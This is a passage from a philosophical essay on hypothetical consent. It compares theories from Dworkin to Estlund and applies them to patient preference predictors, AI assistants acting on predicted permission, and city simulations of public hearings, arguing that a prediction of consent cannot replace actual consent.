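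Much then depends on who counts as an ideal player. As Stark acknowledges, someone could object that good players prefer luck to skill, and anyone who rejects the description of the choosers has no reason to accept what they choose. Her related paper permits a state to coerce people when this promotes their own legitimate aims, while her 2000 article requires a separate argument that they have a duty to obey. The 2000 article's stricter position is easier to defend against Dworkin because, under it, no one may punish a player for breaking a rule she never accepted, however good the rule is.

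In the hospital, this approach applies to the rules, not directly to one patient's treatment. Reasonable people would presumably choose a rule that lets doctors treat unconscious patients who would probably want it, because they might one day need such treatment themselves. They would presumably also require doctors to ask anyone who is awake. Hypothetical agreement can therefore justify a rule that demands actual consent, and under that rule a doctor who treats an awake patient without asking can't defend it by saying the patient would have agreed.

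### Reasons, and the discussion that brings them out

Scanlon's theory reaches much the same rules without giving agreement a basic role. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), Scanlon writes that he somewhat regrets the name "contractualism" because it suggests that morality rests on an actual or hypothetical agreement between the people affected. He thinks it rests on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles. To say that nobody could reasonably reject a principle is to describe how those reasons compare, not to predict how people would vote.

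What someone would actually say about a principle does little to show whether it is justified, because people can refuse unreasonably, and a timid person may accept a principle she had good reason to reject. Scanlon weighs each person's objections to a principle against other people's. He contrasts this approach with that of Gerald Gaus, who asks whether each citizen, by that citizen's own standards, has sufficient reason to prefer the principle to having none at all. Under Gaus's test, a single citizen who thinks that certain people don't deserve help can rule out any moral requirement to help them. Gaus regards the test as a way of respecting each citizen, but Scanlon asks whether it respects the people whose need others dismiss.

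A person's reasons for rejecting a principle can also go beyond its effect on her welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a principle that assigns burdens by race. Someone can reject this principle because it fails to respect her status as a person, even if assigning the same burdens at random would leave somebody else just as badly off.

The awake patient could make a similar complaint about a principle that lets doctors skip asking whenever they feel sure of the answer. She gets the same treatment, but the principle denies her the standing to decide about her own body, and a doctor with time to ask has no comparably strong reason not to. A principle that forbade all treatment of unconscious patients without express consent would fail for a different reason, since many of them would die. These verdicts seem fairly secure, but Scanlon doubts that facts about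 reasons settle every moral question. He calls claims about reasons the bedrock of his theory, then adds that "shifting sand" might be a better description.

Scanlon's test allows one careful person to work out alone what everyone has reason to accept. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to this and wants people to hold real discussions instead of imagining them. According to his discourse ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept it as a participant in a practical discussion. Someone who reasons alone may misunderstand what others need, and those others have no chance to correct the mistake. For example, doctors who wrote a hospital's transfusion rules by themselves might assume that every patient cares most about surviving. A patient whose religion forbids transfusions could tell them otherwise.

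The unconscious patient can't join a discussion about her treatment, but she might have taken part in an earlier one about the hospital's rules. The awake patient could take part too, but that wouldn't count as consent to her own transfusion. A rule that everyone had debated and accepted could still require the doctor to ask her.

Scanlon doubts that interpersonal deliberation gives morality a deeper foundation. He thinks Habermas's theory ultimately depends on claims about reasons much like his own. Even if he is right about the foundation, people may need a real discussion to discover what reasons they and others have. Habermas's theory also still relies partly on hypothetical agreement, because no discussion includes everyone a norm affects, and one can only ask what the missing people could accept.

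### Treating a particular person as she would want

A general rule may direct the doctor to consider what the unconscious patient would have wanted, but why should the patient's own hypothetical consent matter? Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, finds this puzzling because hypothetical consent seems obviously to matter, yet two arguments suggest that it can't.

According to one of them, consent is a power, and a power has no effect unless somebody uses it. A thirsty person gains nothing from the fact that there would have been water under other conditions. According to the other, the patient would consent for reasons such as wanting to live, and these reasons already justify the transfusion. Enoch sets out this second argument in steps, which look like this for the patient:

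1. The transfusion is permissible because she would consent.
2. She would consent because of her underlying reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. The transfusion is therefore permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. Her hypothetical consent therefore does no work in justifying it.

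Enoch grants the first four steps but rejects the fifth. He compares consent to solubility. Several different physical structures may make a substance soluble in water. If a biological effect would occur with any of them, solubility explains the effect better than the particular structure does. The patient might likewise agree because she fears death, because she loves her family, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion is permissible whichever of these is true, her agreement explains this better than her particular reason does. The reply works less well for someone who would have agreed "if rational", because that condition already depends on whether there are good reasons to agree.

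This leaves room for hypothetical consent to matter but doesn't yet show that it does, so Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One would refuse because she is a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against it, the other because he is afraid of needles. Enoch judges that the doctor may treat the anxious patient. He isn't sure about the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is at least more problematic. She identifies with her commitment, while the anxious patient may feel that his fear is foreign to him and want to be rid of it.

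The doctor therefore can't rely on what each patient would say if awake, since both would say no. The doctor needs to know what they would agree to under conditions that bring out the commitments they identify with and filter out desires they feel alienated from. So an accurate prediction of what someone would say may not show what they would agree to under those conditions.

Sometimes it is unclear which forecast to use. Another Christian Scientist might be just as committed but give in and ask for blood when he is about to die. If he is unconscious, his deep commitment counts against the transfusion, but the answer he would have given counts in favour of it. Enoch says he doesn't know what the doctor should do, and suggests that both considerations carry some weight.

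Enoch distinguishes non-alienation, the concern with a person's deep commitments, from sovereignty, which is about who gets to decide. Suppose his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt at dinner even after he insists. She isn't threatening anything central to his identity, but she still offends against his autonomy, because he should have the last word on how much salt he eats, regardless of what he would have decided under other conditions. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation, because treating someone as they would deeply want to be treated doesn't force them to live against their own commitments. But it can't serve sovereignty, which requires the person to actually make the decision.

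The awake patient got a treatment that suited her commitments, but she lost sovereignty because the doctor made a decision that was hers to make. An unconscious patient can't decide anything, so sovereignty doesn't matter in the same way and non-alienation is the main concern. The awake patients in Enoch's article all consent or refuse, but his distinction extends naturally to one whom nobody asks.

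An example that Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil comes close to her case. An absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. Like the unconscious patient, he isn't there to answer, but his absence doesn't seem to entitle anyone to decide for him, perhaps because borrowing a book, unlike giving a transfusion, can usually wait until he gets back.

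Sovereignty matters more in some areas than in others. In sex it matters so much that, if a person has refused, no claim about what they would have agreed to under other conditions could make the sex permissible. A dictatorship that governed in perfect harmony with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship, because the people would have no say. Enoch therefore considers it hopeless to base political authority on hypothetical consent. He can still accept much of Stark's position, since he allows that fitting people's commitments would count in favour of a political system, and she agrees that hypothetical consent alone doesn't entitle the state to force anyone.

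In *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, Fox (2014) tries to reconnect hypothetical consent with obligation by appealing to a person's practical identity. If a principle follows from the core of that identity, the person would consent to it, and violating it would damage her understanding of herself. Fox uses this damage to explain why obligations bind. But the person does the damage to herself, so it doesn't obviously give a doctor or a government any additional right to act against her will.

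### Refusals that don't count

In all these cases, hypothetical consent could at most help where someone had said nothing, or it was one consideration among others. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) argues that it can sometimes put a person under authority even after he has refused. In his example, a flight attendant helping the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and Joe refuses. If authority always required consent, Joe would escape hers simply by behaving despicably, but Estlund thinks he remains under it.

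Estlund starts from the familiar idea that consent can be void, for example when given under threat. Consent theories set conditions for valid consent but not for valid refusal, and he sees no good reason for this difference. He proposes that when it would be wrong to refuse authority, the refusal is sometimes void too, and the person is then in the same moral position as if they had consented. He calls this normative consent.

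Estlund uses "authority" to mean the moral power to create a duty by giving an order. The duty can hold even when the order is mistaken. If the attendant sends Joe for bandages when it would have been wiser to find water first, he should normally still fetch the bandages. His duty also doesn't depend on whether she asked him to accept her authority, because he would have been bound whether he said yes or no.

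This kind of hypothetical consent has little to do with Joe's wishes. He would refuse if she asked, and he did refuse. Estlund wants to know what Joe ought to agree to, so an accurate prediction of his answer would be irrelevant.

Estlund admits he doesn't know exactly when wrongful refusals are void. Someone who has often borrowed a friend's car may be wrong to refuse to lend his own, but the friend still can't take it without permission. A refusal of sex also stands, even if it was wrong. But a roommate who never lets the other play music eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund notes that authority over someone only creates a duty to obey and doesn't permit anyone to interfere with their body or property. He suggests this may be why wrongful refusals of authority might be void when wrongful refusals of sex aren't.

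Normative consent therefore doesn't help the doctor. The unconscious patient can't follow orders, and the doctor needs permission to do something to her body. The awake patient keeps her power to refuse, even if using it would be wrong. At most, a bystander might come under the doctor's authority and have a duty to hold a dressing in place.

Enoch thinks Estlund's theory is especially vulnerable to the argument that hypothetical consent is redundant. Joe's duty to consent comes from facts such as the injuries and the attendant's training, and these may already give him a duty to obey. Estlund answers with the case of a driver who asks a passenger to follow reasonable instructions about taking care of the car. Refusing might be rude enough to be wrong, and this could give the passenger a duty to accept the driver's authority without being the source of that authority. The reply is plausible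 for the car but less convincing for the crash, where the urgency seems to create a duty to obey that doesn't depend on a duty to consent.

Trejo-Mathys writes in *Authority, Legitimacy and Epistemic Accounts of Democratic Law* that Estlund, in his later theory, grants that some people know political truths better than others but denies that this gives them authority to make law. The attendant's training matters because it helps to make Joe's refusal wrong. Citizens' refusal to accept a government's authority may not be wrong in the same way. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* examines Estlund's theory and argues that normative consent can't establish political authority.

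### Which tasks each theory allows

The table compares what hypothetical consent can do in each theory. Several entries about the two patients extend a theory to a case its author didn't discuss.

| Theory | What hypothetical consent can do | Unconscious patient | Awake patient whom nobody asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Draw attention to other reasons, and help justify an act that the person's will favoured at the time | Helps to justify the transfusion | Seems to excuse the doctor, which exposes a gap in the explanation |
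| Stark | Justify moral and political principles, without creating a duty to obey the state | Supports a rule allowing treatment | Supports a rule that doctors must ask |
| Scanlon | Express how people's reasons compare, without adding a reason | Reasons favour a principle allowing treatment | She can reject a principle that lets doctors skip asking |
| Habermas | Guide thinking about norms, which people must then test in real discussion | She could have helped to discuss the rule beforehand | She can join the discussion, and the rule may still require her consent |
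| Enoch | Replace actual consent where the concern is non-alienation | Can make the transfusion permissible | Can't replace her decision |
| Estlund | Put someone under authority if it would be wrong to refuse it | Gives no permission to treat her | Gives no permission to treat her |

Stark, Scanlon and Habermas are mainly concerned with general principles, so for them a forecast of one patient's answer matters only if a justified principle makes it relevant. Enoch gives the patient's own hypothetical consent the largest role. On his view, it can make treating her permissible if it reflects her deep commitments and the decision isn't one she should make herself. Only Estlund uses hypothetical consent to create a duty to obey someone else, and his version depends on what people ought to accept, regardless of what they would actually have said.

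## Whether a model's estimate of consent can do the work of consent

The philosophers stipulate in their examples what the patient would have agreed to. A doctor or an AI assistant has to estimate it, and the estimate can be wrong. Even a correct estimate may not do everything that consent does.

### Giving permission and predicting it

Consent is something a person does. If Chloe phones back and says yes, her answer gives the assistant permission to open an archive that was off limits. She can limit that permission to one email thread, and she can withdraw it. A model's prediction that she would very probably agree is only evidence about her, like a remark from a colleague who knows her well. The prediction changes what the assistant may do only if some moral principle makes her likely answer relevant. Enoch's view supplies such a principle, but only for decisions that she doesn't have to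 make herself.

Better predictions wouldn't give a model's estimate the force of consent. Suppose a landlord's software has never been wrong about who will rent a flat, and on Thursday it predicts that a woman will sign the lease on Friday. Despite the software's record, on Thursday she owes no rent and is free to look at other flats.

Imperfect predictions add another problem, because the company and its employees are harmed by different mistakes. Suppose a company's model predicts which employees would agree to a search, and 90 per cent of those it predicts would say yes actually would. In 1,000 searches, the company gets to look for its file every time, while about 100 people have their archives opened against their will. When the model wrongly predicts a refusal, the company misses a search that the employee would have allowed. The company therefore has a good reason to look for mistaken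 refusals and much less reason to look for mistaken yeses.

### Substituted judgment in medicine

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that a quarter to a third of adults in hospital can't decide for themselves when an important decision comes up. A relative or another surrogate then usually tries to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. A model could help answer the factual question, but a more accurate answer would not support the moral claim.

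Substituted judgment applies only if the patient left no instructions, either in a written advance directive or in earlier conversations. If nobody knows anything about the patient's values, the surrogate chooses what would benefit the patient most. Funer and Hempeler put instructions first partly because instructions are better evidence than an inference. But they also quote the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A patient who signs one has made a decision that others can follow or override, which isn't true of a patient whose wishes have only been inferred.

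Surrogates misjudge what the patient would want in about a third of cases, according to a review of studies that gave hypothetical scenarios to both. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, say that surrogates do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. That seems too pessimistic for surrogates in general, but the patient's wishes matter most in unclear cases.

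Hospitals still ask relatives, whose authority doesn't rest only on how accurately they guess the patient's wishes. A stranger who guessed slightly better wouldn't gain the right to decide. The patient may have chosen the relatives, and they have to answer to the rest of the family for the decision.

### A predictor for one patient

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) proposed predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people. A clinician might enter that the patient is a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD, severe Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia, and a computer would predict whether he wants antibiotics. Critics objected that this ignores the man's own values and reasons.

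Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 by proposing the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on one person's emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to hypothetical questions, ideally with that person's prior permission. In one of the paper's examples, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A model based on similar women might predict that she wouldn't, while a model trained on her own writing might predict that she would.

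The P4 would also estimate how S would want others to make the decision. She might prefer to leave it to her husband, even if he was likely to guess wrong about the treatment she wanted. In that case, a more accurate forecast would not be a reason to overrule him.

The evidence so far is modest. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models, none of them a language model, to predict who would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and even the model that used only demographic facts predicted better than the participants' partners did. But 70.6 per cent is only slightly above surrogates' usual accuracy, and a predictor that always gave the more common answer might also do well, depending on how evenly people's wishes split.

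*Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues) tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients generated from the choices of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in expected survival, cost and limits on health. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the others correctly 70.5 per cent of the time. After seeing only five, it was right 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better, but this study tested predictions of simulated choices rather than those of actual patients.

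In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hope that interviews could raise accuracy to about 85 per cent, which they say would be much better than most surrogates. They take this figure from the 2024 interview study, where it was a normalised accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the raw percentages of correct answers reported for surrogates.

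### Objections to the predictor

Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, argue that even an accurate predictor wouldn't respect a patient's autonomy, since a decision can match the patient's wishes by chance. They think respect requires another person who understands the patient's reasons and takes responsibility for the decision. Both later worked on the Swiss predictor, so they evidently consider such tools worth testing.

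In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues point out that it helps to know whether Grandpa wants treatment even if nobody knows why. This seems right as far as it goes, since a surrogate who understands him well but guesses wrong still gives him a treatment he didn't want. In *It is not about autonomy* (2024), Annoni agrees with the critics that delivering the right treatment isn't the same as respecting autonomy. But he thinks other benefits, such as honouring a patient's unique identity and easing the burden on surrogates, could justify a predictor.

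Starke and Jox also doubt that surrogates could remain in charge. Once a predictor had a better record than relatives, they would hardly dare to disagree with it, and its prediction would in effect become the decision. Earp and colleagues reply that using it should be optional and that hospital policies should leave people responsible. But a policy that assigns responsibility to a patient's daughter may do little to help her if she is frightened and has to explain why she knows her father better than a predictor that is usually right.

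The predictions are also hard to check. If a patient dies after doctors withhold treatment, nobody can ask whether that was what he wanted. If he recovers, his preferences may have changed in the meantime. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Earp and colleagues therefore suggest comparing predictors with surrogates on hypothetical scenarios, and studying people shortly before they lose the capacity to decide.

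But they also say that the P4 should predict the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even if the person would have refused it out of fear of needles. This is close to Enoch's view and makes testing harder still, because the available tests score predictions against the choices people state, including choices made out of fear.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's messages contain evidence about the decision, relatives and doctors should read it directly, because training strips away the date, the recipient and whether a remark was a joke. If the messages contain no such evidence, she argues, the model falls back on what people in general tend to want but may still write in the patient's style. She proposes a tool that finds relevant statements and quotes them with their context.

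The dilemma is less clear-cut than it seems, because a person may have left dozens of hints that are informative only when taken together, and a model might weigh them better than a relative would. Her point about false confidence is stronger. The family can judge for themselves how much a quotation from S's emails shows, but when a model answers in S's voice, they can't see how little evidence there may be for the answer.

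Mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns that medical records often under-document the preferences of marginalised patients. It adds that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust. A model can't infer from a missing order alone whether a patient wanted resuscitation or had never trusted a doctor enough to discuss it.

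Funer and Hempeler would rather see AI help people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of encouraging people to write them have had little success, and cite a review that found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life. They welcome the suggestion that a P4 could draft a directive for someone who can still edit and approve it. The prediction would then be a proposal that became a decision only if the person approved it.

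### From the hospital to public decisions

In both medicine and public decisions, somebody has to act without hearing from everyone affected, and doing nothing also has consequences. But the two differ in ways that mostly weaken the case for simulation.

| | Unconscious patient | People who use a public clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone ask them? | No | Yes, in most cases, if the city takes the time |
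| Whose wishes count? | Mainly the patient's | Those of many people who want different things |
| Who sets the deadline? | The illness | Mostly the city |
| Does the decision-maker gain from a particular answer? | Ideally not | Often, for example by saving money |
| Can anyone check the estimate? | Rarely | Yes, by asking people |

Doctors resort to substituted judgment because the patient can't answer. A city that simulates its residents could usually ask them, but finds that slow or expensive. It is most like a doctor who doesn't ask a patient who is awake. Only a few members of the public, such as infants, are like the unconscious patient. Even perfect forecasts of what each resident wants wouldn't show how to settle conflicts between residents, a problem that hardly arises when one patient's wishes are decisive.

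*Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutions that simulate people who can't answer might begin to simulate people they could ask. In its hypothetical example, a clinic builds a model of Diego, a patient with depression, from therapy transcripts, prescriptions and phone use, then simulates how he would react to possible changes in his treatment. Diego thinks that involving his family would harm him, but the model predicts otherwise. His therapist may come to regard his disagreement as a symptom that the model predicted.

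Bonagiri and colleagues call this "simulation without participation", and also worry about employers who simulate whether staff would unionise and governments that simulate whether the public would comply with a policy. Human-subjects ethics requires researchers to treat participants with respect, but these simulations may not count as research. Rules about automated decisions may not apply either, because the simulation can change how a therapist sees Diego before anyone makes a formal decision. They want independent review of high-risk simulations, and think simulated publics should supplement participation, never replace it.

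### What could give a simulated agreement standing

Prior authorisation is the strongest basis for acting on a simulated answer, because it is real consent. Chloe could sign a statement allowing the assistant to act on a simulation of her answer about work emails if nobody can reach her. A simulated yes would then count because she had agreed to let it count, just as two friends can agree to be bound by a coin toss even though the coin doesn't predict anything. Her signature would give the permission, though the simulation's accuracy would affect whether she was wise to sign.

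Such a signature can easily be too broad. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that consent to the use of one's data isn't consent to being modelled. They want separate permissions for collecting data, building the model, running simulations, acting on the results and sharing them with others. They also want people to be able to refuse without losing access to work or care. A blanket form that Chloe had to sign on her first day wouldn't meet these conditions.

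A person's consent to a digital duplicate doesn't entitle the duplicate to do everything she can do. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) uses a test by the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, which permits a duplicate if the person consents, some good comes of it, others know they are dealing with a duplicate, someone limits the risks, and the situation doesn't require the real person. Giving consent seems clearly to require the real person, unless she has delegated it.

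A right to inspect and correct the model would help with errors. Bonagiri and colleagues think people should be able to say "this does not represent me" without proving a technical fault. But someone who could correct a model may leave it unchanged without having approved it. Most of Habermolt's users, for instance, never revised an opinion, perhaps because they never looked.

Later approval doesn't mean there was permission at the time. If Chloe returns and says the search was fine, she gives up a complaint she might have made. Her approval is less convincing if the launch has already succeeded and her colleagues have received their bonuses, since objecting would make her look ungrateful. An operator who counts on such approval also puts someone else's right to refuse at risk.

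Reversible actions need less justification because they leave the decision to the person. The assistant could ask the company to preserve Chloe's archive so that the thread isn't lost. Chloe could undo this when she gets back, but she couldn't undo an email that David had already read.

Finally, someone has to answer for the result, and making the company liable could correct the lopsided incentive described earlier. Suppose a search is worth $400 to the company, and the company owes $5,000 to any employee whose archive it opens against their will. Searching then pays only if the chance of a refusal is below 400/5,000, or 8 per cent, so the company would want a model that finds the people who would refuse. But an employee who hears about the money has a reason to claim afterwards that she would have said no. The company could reduce this problem by regularly asking a random sample of staff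 about possible searches in advance, with no money at stake, and comparing their answers with the model's.

### Choosing the parties and repeating the run

Whoever runs a simulation decides who takes part, what the personas know, what counts as agreement and what happens if they don't reach it. After an unwelcome result, whoever runs the simulation can change any of these or run it again unchanged.

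In the earlier example, a simulation reached consensus on 95 per cent of the rules that staff would accept and 20 per cent of those they would reject, so consensus in a single run raised the probability of acceptance from 50 to 83 per cent. Suppose instead that the employer makes up to ten independent runs and reports only the first consensus. The chance of at least one consensus is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, for a rule that staff would reject, and almost 100 per cent for one they would accept. The reported consensus therefore raises the probability of acceptance only from 50 to 53 per cent.

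Publishing every run would solve this part of the problem. Someone who saw that eight of ten runs had failed would draw the opposite conclusion from someone who saw only a success. An operator could also commit to a design before the first run, as researchers do when they preregister a study. It would publish the list of parties, the sources for the personas, the no-agreement baseline, the model, the number of runs, the test for agreement and what it will do after each possible result.

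The operator could still try out designs in private and register the one that gives the result it wants. To make this harder, an independent body could choose the model by lot after registration and run the simulation itself. It could also let opponents of the proposal write the personas for their own side. The audit logs that Bonagiri and colleagues propose would record the model version, the instructions and how the institution used the output, so an investigator could reconstruct what happened.

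Running a simulation honestly and openly does not make a bad design fair. Ten runs of the same model share any bias it has, and a city can publicly register a list of parties that leaves somebody out. The people who will have to live with the result therefore need a say in the design, and giving them one means the city has already begun to consult them.

### A parcel in the rain

A household robot sees a parcel on a neighbour's doorstep as it starts to rain. Nobody answers the door or the phone. The robot could move the parcel two metres to a dry spot under the porch and leave a note.

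On Levine and colleagues' view, it should, because the neighbour would benefit and nobody would lose. Their written instructions could lead to a different result, because they direct a model to apply an obvious rule when little is at stake, and there is an obvious rule against handling other people's property. But Levine and colleagues also want systems to read rules in light of their purpose, and this rule exists partly to keep people's things safe. A full simulated negotiation would waste computing time.

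Supporters of briefed AI representatives would have the robot contact the neighbour's agent, if there is one. The agent's briefing might include her preference for deliveries under the porch. If the briefing doesn't cover parcels, the agent should report that, and the robot would have to rely on ordinary neighbourliness, which is still enough to justify moving the box.

Someone who uses simulations only to find arguments might learn that the neighbour could think the parcel was stolen, because the courier's photo shows it by the door. This is a good reason to leave the note where she will see it. On this view, the robot should move the parcel because rain would damage it and moving it would barely inconvenience her, not because a simulated neighbour agreed.

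Critics who insist on participation can accept this too, because the robot gains no power over the neighbour. She can move the parcel back and ask the robot not to touch her deliveries again. The critics would object only if a property company had robots handle every tenant's parcels without asking the tenants.

All four positions therefore permit moving the parcel without relying on the neighbour's simulated agreement. Opening the box to check whether the contents were dry would be different. She might well want that too, but she couldn't undo it, and it can wait until she gets home.

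### A clinic that closes after a simulated hearing

A city wants to close a neighbourhood clinic. It builds 200 personas from census data and has them negotiate with personas of officials and taxpayers. The personas agree that the clinic should close and a free bus should take patients to a hospital across town. The council cites the agreement and closes the clinic.

The result may depend on a baseline the city chose. Suppose a regular patient values the open clinic at 10 points, the bus at 4, and having neither at 0. If the simulation assumes that the clinic will otherwise close with no replacement, the bus is a gain of 4 points, and the patient's persona has reason to accept it. If the clinic would otherwise stay open, replacing it with the bus is a loss of 6 points. An accurate persona would refuse, and there would be no agreement.

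Even Levine and colleagues' proposal doesn't support the closure. They want real bargaining in cases like this, and their standard of mutual benefit would rule out the deal anyway if the clinic could stay open. If the city can't keep the clinic open, it could use the simulation to look for better replacements than the bus, but it should then negotiate with actual patients.

Supporters of AI representatives would reject this hearing because nobody briefed the personas. A second hearing with agents that patients had briefed and could correct would be much better evidence. But Anthis and colleagues' agents can't accept a proposal on a person's behalf, so patients would still have to approve the terms themselves. The city would also need to reach patients who have no agent, likely including some of the clinic's older and poorer patients.

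People who want simulations only as a source of arguments would read the transcript but disregard the personas' agreement. A persona might mention, for example, that the bus stops running before the night shift ends, which officials can check against the timetable. The council would still have to hear from residents and then defend its decision with reasons that don't depend on the simulation.

For critics such as Agnew and colleagues, the closure shows how substituting simulated patients for real ones takes away the patients' chance to object. The city holds the power and saves the money, and it can't claim the patients were impossible to reach, since they come to the clinic. The remedy is to suspend the closure and hold a real hearing while the staff and the building are still there, because a vote to reopen would achieve little after the doctors have found other jobs.

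The positions also agree on this case, at least about what the simulated hearing can't justify. An emergency would change the verdict. If an engineer found that the clinic's roof might fall in, the city should move everyone out that afternoon, and it would need no simulated agreement to do so. It could ask the patients the next day where they want to be treated during the repairs.
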